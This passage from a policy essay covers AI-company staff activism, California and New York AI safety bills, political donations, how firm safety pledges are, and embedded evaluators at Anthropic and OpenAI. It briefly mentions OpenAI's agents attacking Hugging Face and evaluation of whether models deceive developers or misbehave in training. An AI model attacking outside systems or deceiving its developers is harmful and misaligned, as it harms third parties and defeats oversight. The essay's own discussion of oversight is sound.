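| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Dropped |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue at which the full duties apply | $100 million a year | $500 million a year |
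| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Lawful activity of the federal government | No exemption | Exempt |

The loss of protection for contractors matters most to the labour movement, because it leaves out many raters and data labellers.

The unions may not have endorsed all of this, because the new text appeared only days before the list of supporters, and the Assembly committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The unions' support does not show that they shaped the bill, and the changes on record mostly favoured the industry. KQED made much the same judgement in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

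New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties from January 2027, was also weakened. The legislature had set a maximum fine of $10 million for a first violation, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it down to $1 million.

Illinois legislators went further in 2026 with SB 315. Gizmodo reported that Build American AI, an industry-backed advocacy group, said it supported the bill but criticised a requirement involving third parties. Outside checks had also been among the first provisions removed from SB 53. They are riskier for a developer than publishing its own account of its safety work, because an outsider may disagree with that account.

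### The bills unions write themselves

Unions have put more of their own effort into bills about how employers use AI on workers. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 7 in 2025, which would have regulated automated decisions about staff. Governor Newsom vetoed it that October because he considered it too broad.

The federation returned in 2026 with SB 947. As amended in June, the bill forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). Its companion, SB 951, requires 60 days' notice before technology displaces a specified number of workers and gives those workers the first chance to bid for other jobs with the employer, according to the California Legislature's *SB 951* (2026). An amendment applied SB 951 to job losses that AI causes "in whole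 or in substantial part". Employers would probably argue over that phrase, since companies usually have several reasons for layoffs.

These bills met more resistance in the state Senate than the safety bills did.

| Bill | Subject | Labour's role | State Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Catastrophic risk | Supporter | 32–1 |
| SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk | Supporter | 37–0 |
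| SB 7 (2025) | Automated decisions at work | Sponsor | 27–10 |
| SB 947 (2026) | Automated decisions at work | Sponsor | 29–9 |

This is probably because SB 53 regulates a few very large companies, while a workplace bill affects employers of every kind. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* records opposition from a broad coalition of business groups, and several public employers also wanted changes.

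### Job protection in the name of safety

A critic of safety bills could say that labour support turns them into job protection, and there is some basis for this suspicion. *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) notes that many screen actors see generative AI as an existential threat to their livelihoods. A union whose members feel this way might support almost any law that hindered AI companies.

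The text of SB 53 is good evidence against the idea that unions used the bill to protect jobs. It does not restrict layoffs or the automation of anyone's job. The only special role it gives labour is three of the 14 seats on a consortium that will plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Unions also had no need to hide job protections in SB 53, because they were openly asking for them in SB 7. Hollywood supporters of SB 1047 also wrote that the bill was "not about protecting artists" but about protecting everyone.

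Safety campaigners probably have more reason to worry that union support will be shallow. If a governor will sign only one AI bill, a union will prefer the one that protects its members' jobs. Construction unions may oppose some limits on AI training.

Security rules could also cause conflict between safety campaigners and unions. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they stop insiders from stealing or altering unreleased models, which gives them a reason to watch their staff closely. SB 947 restricts employers who analyse workers' behaviour to predict their actions. A safety campaigner may want software that flags a researcher who seems likely to steal a model, while a union would see the same software as surveillance. The two sides could negotiate a rule that a person must review any such warning before the company acts on it.

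### Federal pre-emption

Pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state laws, would put both the unions' bills and the safety bills at risk. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The AFL-CIO opposed this provision, and the Senate removed it in July by a vote of 99 to 1. That October, the AFL-CIO began a campaign for AI laws that included work with its state bodies, which gave it more reason to defend the states' power to pass them. In December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

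In March 2026, the White House released a framework that again called on Congress to overturn state AI rules. Union leaders said this would harm workers, according to Bloomberg Government, which also notes that the framework left out workplace safety and discrimination. Because of those omissions, unions had little to gain from trading state laws for a federal one.

Supporters of pre-emption argue that a patchwork of state laws is hard to follow. They can also use the unions' own reasoning, since a federal law would create a more level playing field than a state one. This is a fair argument for a strong federal standard, but it does not justify removing state laws before one exists. Pre-emption would also remove state law as a step between workplace pressure and federal policy. Robert Bruno, who directs a labour education programme at the University of Illinois, told Bloomberg Government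 that workers' protections usually start with pressure in individual workplaces and only later reach state or federal policy.

The alliance against pre-emption may be fragile. Under the March framework, Congress would also protect people's voices and likenesses from unauthorised AI copies, which SAG-AFTRA's members want very much. Congress could give actors that protection while overriding state laws that warehouse workers or safety campaigners rely on. If it overrode only the state laws on frontier models, most unions would lose no laws they had sponsored.

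### OpenAI staff and Greg Brockman's donations

One aim of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, was pre-emption. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave the network $25 million. It supports candidates who favour light regulation, though it says it wants federal rules and opposes only policies that would stifle innovation.

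In February 2026, after Anthropic gave $20 million to a group campaigning for more regulation, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told staff in a memo that the company would not make similar donations, Gold reported for CNN. Many employees were not satisfied. In May, they pressed Lehane at a tense meeting to clarify OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future, according to an employee quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

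OpenAI responded on 1 June with *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which stated that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI" and that Brockman had donated in a personal capacity. Some staff were pleased. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, said they could now show the statement to congressional staff, which suggests that some researchers were talking to Congress themselves.

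The statement left unclear how separate OpenAI and Leading the Future were. Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future. In May, the head of Build American AI, Leading the Future's advocacy arm, had told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders. Leading the Future denied ever receiving money from OpenAI. The Build American AI head may have been counting Brockman's money as OpenAI's, which is the confusion the staff were complaining about.

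Employees may also have changed OpenAI's position on a bill. They had expressed disappointment that the company supported an Illinois proposal to shield AI companies from liability. Within weeks, OpenAI stopped supporting the proposal and endorsed SB 315, which was much stricter. The timing is consistent with staff influence, but Brockman's donations were attracting bad publicity at the same time. Leading the Future also softened its position and endorsed the RAISE Act, although it had no safety researchers threatening to quit. It may have been following OpenAI, or both may have noticed that opposing every state law was becoming unpopular.

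### The Guardrails Alliance and staff donations

Some OpenAI employees decided to fund the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports AI regulation and opposes Leading the Future. It launched in June 2026 with money from tech workers, unions and parents. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026) reported that it had about $5 million available. According to its federal filing, it had received only $741,778 by 30 June, so the $5 million may have included pledges. Leading the Future's main super PAC had received about $76 million by then.

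*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven current OpenAI employees gave the alliance more than $215,000, of which research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe gave $200,000. He said that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that held companies accountable.

The local news site Mission Local examined federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly supported the same candidates. This put Anthropic's employees on the same side as their chief executive, while OpenAI's employees opposed their president. The candidates who stood out were Wiener, who was running for Congress in San Francisco, and Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act.

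| Donations, January 2025 to June 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Senior executive | Dario Amodei: $1 million to Public First, which favours regulation | Greg and Anna Brockman: $25 million to Leading the Future |
| Staff, to super PACs that favour regulation | $2.2 million to Public First; $790,000 to Dream NYC | $205,000 to the Guardrails Alliance; $200,000 to Dream NYC |
| Staff, directly to Bores | $254,000 from 45 people | $86,000 from 16 people |
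| Staff, directly to Wiener | About $200,000 from 34 people | $93,000 from 17 people |

Google DeepMind's staff gave at least $320,000 to federal races, but $250,000 came from one engineer. The $2.2 million that Anthropic's staff gave to Public First came from five people. These totals therefore reflect the preferences of a few wealthy employees much more than those of the workforce.

Direct donations are a slightly broader measure, because US law caps them at $7,000 per candidate across a primary and a general election. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Anthropic employees had given over $880,000 directly to campaigns by the end of March 2026. The average was more than $12,500 per donor, which still implies only about 70 donors. Transformer also argues that a dollar given directly is worth more to a candidate than a dollar spent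 by a super PAC, because the campaign decides how to spend it. Transformer's main funder supports AI safety work, but the donation figures come from public filings.

Bores's campaign was the first big test, and he narrowly lost his primary in June. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, but groups on his side spent more than $19 million, so he did not lose for lack of money. Much of the money supporting him did not come from workers. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) shows that a super PAC backing him received nearly $10 million from Public First Action, the group Anthropic had given $20 million.

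Jack Schlossberg, a rival candidate, used this to attack Bores, calling the race "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", according to Fortune (2026). Bores replied that teachers, tech workers and safety advocates had united behind him because they believed in regulation. Schlossberg's description fits the largest sums, but company rivalry doesn't explain why OpenAI's researchers gave money to oppose their own company's president.

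A political donation by AI staff can help elect someone who will constrain all developers, but it gives the staff no direct leverage at work, because their employer can refuse them just as easily. AI staff and unions can help in different ways. A few dozen researchers can provide money and explain to a legislator how a model might fail. Unions such as SEIU can provide far more people to vote and knock on doors.

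## How firm the concessions are

A developer can make a concession while its staff are protesting and withdraw it once they are back at work. It can also leave a promise in place and ignore it. How easily it can do either depends largely on the concession's form, which can range from a chief executive's social media post to a state law.

### From a public statement to a statute

The table starts with the form that a developer can abandon most easily.

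| Form | Who can change it | Who can detect a breach | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The company, at any time | Anyone, if the promise concerns something visible | Bad publicity; rarely, a claim that the company misled customers or investors |
| Company policy | Managers, sometimes with the board's approval | Staff who do the work | An internal complaint; in some cases a fine under SB 53 |
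| Term in an individual contract | The employer and the employee together | The employee | A legal claim by that employee |
| Collective agreement | The employer and the union together, usually when it expires | Union members and officials | Arbitration or a court in the US; mostly industrial action in Britain |
| Statute | Legislators; courts can also strike it down | Regulators and whistleblowers | Fines or court orders |

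The ranking is approximate. SB 53 is a statute, but its maximum fine of $1 million is trivial for a frontier developer. The developer might worry more about an arbitrator who could order it to stop using a system.

A statute can also make a company policy firmer. Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a fine if they don't follow it. A developer may still rewrite its framework, but it must publish any important change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. Staff who win a safety constraint in California therefore have a good reason to get it into the framework, not just a blog post.

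A term in an individual contract protects only the person who has it. An employer normally needs the employee's agreement to change it, but most US employers can dismiss staff at any time for almost any reason, so they can make accepting a new term a condition of keeping the job. An employer's promise not to enforce a term is weaker still. In October 2026, for example, Google told Google DeepMind staff that it would not enforce the lifelong ban on criticism in their contracts, but it did not remove the clause.

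### Collective agreements in the United States and Britain

Section 301 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947 lets a US union sue an employer in federal court for breaking a collective agreement. Most disputes go instead to an arbitrator, a private judge whom both sides accept. In three 1960 cases involving the steelworkers' union, the Supreme Court told judges to send a dispute to arbitration unless the contract clearly excluded it, and not to overturn an arbitrator's decision that was based on the contract. In return for arbitration, unions usually promise not to strike while the contract lasts.

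A lawful clause on sales or training would be less secure than one on pay, even if a developer agreed to it. The union could enforce both during the contract. When the contract expires, an employer must generally keep the old pay and hours until the two sides reach a new agreement or a deadlock, but it can immediately drop a permissive clause, such as one on sales or training.

Under section 179 of Britain's Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, a collective agreement is legally binding only if it is in writing and states that the parties intend it to be. Few agreements include such a statement. If an employer breaks one without it, the union can complain or ballot its members for a strike, but it cannot sue for breach of the agreement.

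Individual employees can sometimes enforce part of a collective agreement, because it may become a term of their own contracts. Courts allow this only for terms that are definite enough and suit an individual contract, such as those on pay. In 2004 the Court of Appeal ruled against a worker at the carmaker MG Rover who had relied on a collective promise of no compulsory redundancies, because the judges thought the promise expressed an aim, not a contractual right.

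A right to refuse work would probably pass this test, since it concerns what an individual employee has to do, but a pledge not to sell to armies probably would not. To make the pledge enforceable, DeepMind's staff would have to persuade Google to sign an agreement that expressly says it is legally binding, and Google would have little reason to sign.

### Promises that did not last

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, turning down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much. According to Lovely, they rejected Facebook's offer because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to share their ethical concerns and refused a clause guaranteeing an independent ethics board. Google agreed that such a board would govern any AGI DeepMind built, and that armed forces would never use DeepMind's technology. The board met only once, in 2015, and Google does not seem to have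 publicly explained why.

These concessions were terms of a contract, which should have made them fairly firm. But the founders, who were best placed to enforce them, now worked for Google, and the contract would offer little protection if they no longer wanted to sue. Neither DeepMind's staff nor the public could read the terms.

Google's 2018 pledge on weapons, which followed the Maven protests, was a company policy that also ruled out surveillance violating international norms. Google removed both limits in February 2025, and Demis Hassabis, one of the DeepMind founders who had obtained the military ban in 2014, helped to announce the change. When Time asked him whether the change was a compromise to let him keep pursuing AGI, he denied it and cited "much bigger geopolitical uncertainties". He said companies needed to work with governments because nobody could take the success of democratic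 values for granted any more.

This is a serious argument for helping democratic governments defend themselves, but a less convincing one for dropping the limit on surveillance, since a company can help a democracy without violating international norms.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI much more capable than people, by a team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that managers had repeatedly rejected its requests for chips. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly explained why. When Leike complained about the shortage as he resigned, Sam Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had "a lot more to do".

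The wording of OpenAI's promise made it hard to enforce. The promise set no yearly amounts, so OpenAI could have claimed in 2024 that most of the computing power was still to come. It also fixed the total at 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, which became a smaller share of the company's capacity as it bought more chips.

Anthropic made a more specific pledge the same year, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with the dangers of its models. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped the commitment to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if it stopped while less careful developers continued. It could have made the same argument in 2023, so a more likely reason for the change is that Anthropic had hoped rivals or governments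 would adopt similar limits, and by 2026 most of them had not.

Lovely calls promises with nothing to back them up "marketing", though he makes an exception for Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. He underrates their effect while they last. Google's pledge was official policy for more than six years, and staff could cite it when they objected to a project. However, Google and Anthropic backed away from their pledges when competition made them harder to keep, which is when staff would most want them kept.

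### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving them "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess models during and after training. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman replied the same day that OpenAI "will do the same", according to The Guardian's *We must slow the pace*.

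Neither chief executive had settled the terms. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control by the company. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

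Ten days later Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. OpenAI signed its agreements in November with METR and three other research organisations: Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, which studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
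|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff; Anthropic promised ongoing access | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Information | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see | Selected models, records and researchers, which vary by assessor |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before detailed talks with staff who are not on an approved list |
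| Publication | No prior approval; limited redactions, which METR may discuss | OpenAI may request redactions; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

The details about METR come from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which both rely heavily on Anthropic's account. METR's experience so far is mixed. METR lists two reviews of parts of Anthropic's latest risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November. But Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence in METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, so readers cannot always check METR's conclusions, even when it has the right to publish them.

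Anthropic's other evaluators are less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, the first one Anthropic named, already ran a joint business group with the company, which will pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company they have other significant business with. Anthropic also has a lower tier of evaluators, who need its permission to publish.

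OpenAI has not done what Altman promised, and the best evidence comes from its own assessors. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed.

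OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

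The arrangement still has some value. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and office space. It can report publicly what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its findings without redactions. Transluce was due to start only in early December, so it is too soon to judge the results. It plans a more complete assessment in 2027, but the two sides have not agreed on the details.

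OpenAI has meanwhile begun to measure itself against an easier promise. It says the assessments support its commitments under September's voluntary White House accord, in which companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI can probably do this without giving anyone employee-level access.

### How much staff pressure mattered

Amodei said he made his September proposals because AI had been progressing faster since the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He did not mention staff pressure, but his essay came days after Jacob Coxon announced he was resigning from Anthropic. Its title also echoed that of the July staff statement, "Pacing the Frontier", and he linked to the statement's website. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman says that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI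 in recent weeks.

Staff probably influenced the timing of the promises more than their content. The July statement had mentioned stronger oversight but not evaluators inside companies, and the attack on Hugging Face would have pressured both companies even if nobody had resigned.

By November OpenAI was also under pressure from government. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the week the company announced its assessors, claiming that it had put growth ahead of safety. ITPro also says OpenAI admitted that political pressure had forced it to act, but quotes the company as saying only that the assessments support its commitments under the accord.

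Researchers may also influence developers through their choice of employer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices led them to join. After a few recruits have done this, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Recruits can do this without a union. But Amodei is praising his own company's strategy, and Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some recruits may name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

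Staff had less influence over how OpenAI carried out its promise. Mikita Balesni says that in his last week there, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. The October dismissals then left fewer people inside the company to press the point.

### Why some demands are easier to grant

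Developers have given way on speech and consultation more often than on contracts or training. The most obvious reason is that cancelling a Pentagon contract or pausing training would hurt the business far more than some bad publicity from former employees' criticism or the time managers spend consulting staff. Similarly, studios and ports were more willing to give unions notice of new technology, or jobs alongside it, than to give up the technology.

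Concessions also differ in how easily a company can reverse them. A company can stop consulting staff next year or decline to renew a six-week assessment, but it cannot recover the time it lost to a pause if its rivals kept training, and a customer that has moved to a rival may not come back. Managers who are unsure about a demand will therefore prefer a trial they can end. This makes an easily won concession less valuable to staff unless it comes with a minimum length.

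Announcing a promise brings a company good publicity, and the promise carries less risk if nobody can check whether the company keeps it. An employee can read her own contract to see whether a gag clause is still there, but she cannot easily find out how much computing power another team received. Even Google may be unable to see what the Pentagon does with its models on a classified network. Staff therefore have the most reason to be suspicious of a prominent announcement about something that only managers can measure.

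Developers do sometimes accept large losses, as OpenAI did when it paused part of its training in summer 2026. But OpenAI had its own reasons to fear continuing, so stopping was a smaller net loss. Amodei now supports legal limits on the pace of AI development but still considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable". This is consistent with the bargaining model, because each company loses less by slowing down if the law also slows its rivals.

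### Staff as monitors

In his November post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposes that organised staff check whether companies keep their promises. Executives who intend to keep a promise have trouble convincing outsiders, because nobody inside the company can hold them to it. If a union would investigate and publicise a broken promise, breaking one would harm the company more, so outsiders would have more reason to believe the company's promises. Alexander thinks this could help companies whose staff already trust their managers. He also suggests that staff set a date by which a company must give evaluators the access it promised.

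Such a group could have helped, for example, when OpenAI did not deliver the computing power it had promised. Members of the team knew that the chips were not arriving, but the public learned this about ten months after the promise, when the team's leaders had resigned. An organised group could have published the share of the promised amount that the team had received so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power as commercially sensitive, but a percentage would reveal much less than the total.

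Monitors would have been less useful against Google's change to its weapons policy or Anthropic's decision on pausing, because both companies announced what they were doing. To counter an announced change, staff need some power to delay or prevent it. They could ask for six months' notice before a company weakens a safety policy, which would place little burden on the company and give staff time to respond. Managers might still refuse, since staff could use the notice period to campaign against the change.

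Staff and evaluators could be more effective together. An employee who cannot publish what she finds may know what an evaluator should ask for, and the evaluator may be able to publish it. Anthropic's arrangement with METR seems to allow this kind of cooperation. OpenAI makes it harder, because Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI's staff could usefully demand the right to talk to any assessor without managers finding out.

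Companies can reasonably object that monitoring puts confidential information at risk. According to Reuters, they fear that even evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, and have discussed asking staff to watch the evaluators work. A union has many more members than an evaluation team, and some of what they know, such as how to get round a model's safeguards, would be dangerous if made public. The union could say publicly only whether a promise had been kept, and give the evidence to an evaluator or regulator. Its members would still take a personal risk. Alexander warns that companies check how often each employee opened a document that later leaked.

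Employees also know only part of what their company does, and even people with permission to investigate can struggle to learn more. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than people's. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) A staff group could combine what its members on different teams know, but if it raised no concerns, that would not prove the company had kept a promise, and one false alarm could make managers and journalists ignore the group's next warning.

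Financial interest is a harder problem. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and most of its staff would presumably fail that test. Someone about to sell shares worth millions has a strong reason not to publicise a breach. Evaluators have conflicts too. Goodfire, for example, reportedly turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for over $5 billion, and any evaluator that annoys a developer may lose its access. But staff and evaluators depend on the developer in different ways, so the developer would find it harder to silence both.

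AI researchers also have no mandate from the public. This matters less when they check whether a company has kept its own promises than when they choose which limits it should accept. They could still enforce promises selectively, for example by watching a military pledge closely and neglecting one about testing for biological weapons. A group would be easier to trust if it published a complete list of the company's promises and reported on each one.

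Regulators have a better claim to act for the public, and they can demand documents that neither a union nor an invited evaluator could obtain. In November Amodei proposed that the law require embedded evaluators. If such a law gave the evaluators a right of access, staff could take their evidence to someone the company could not remove.
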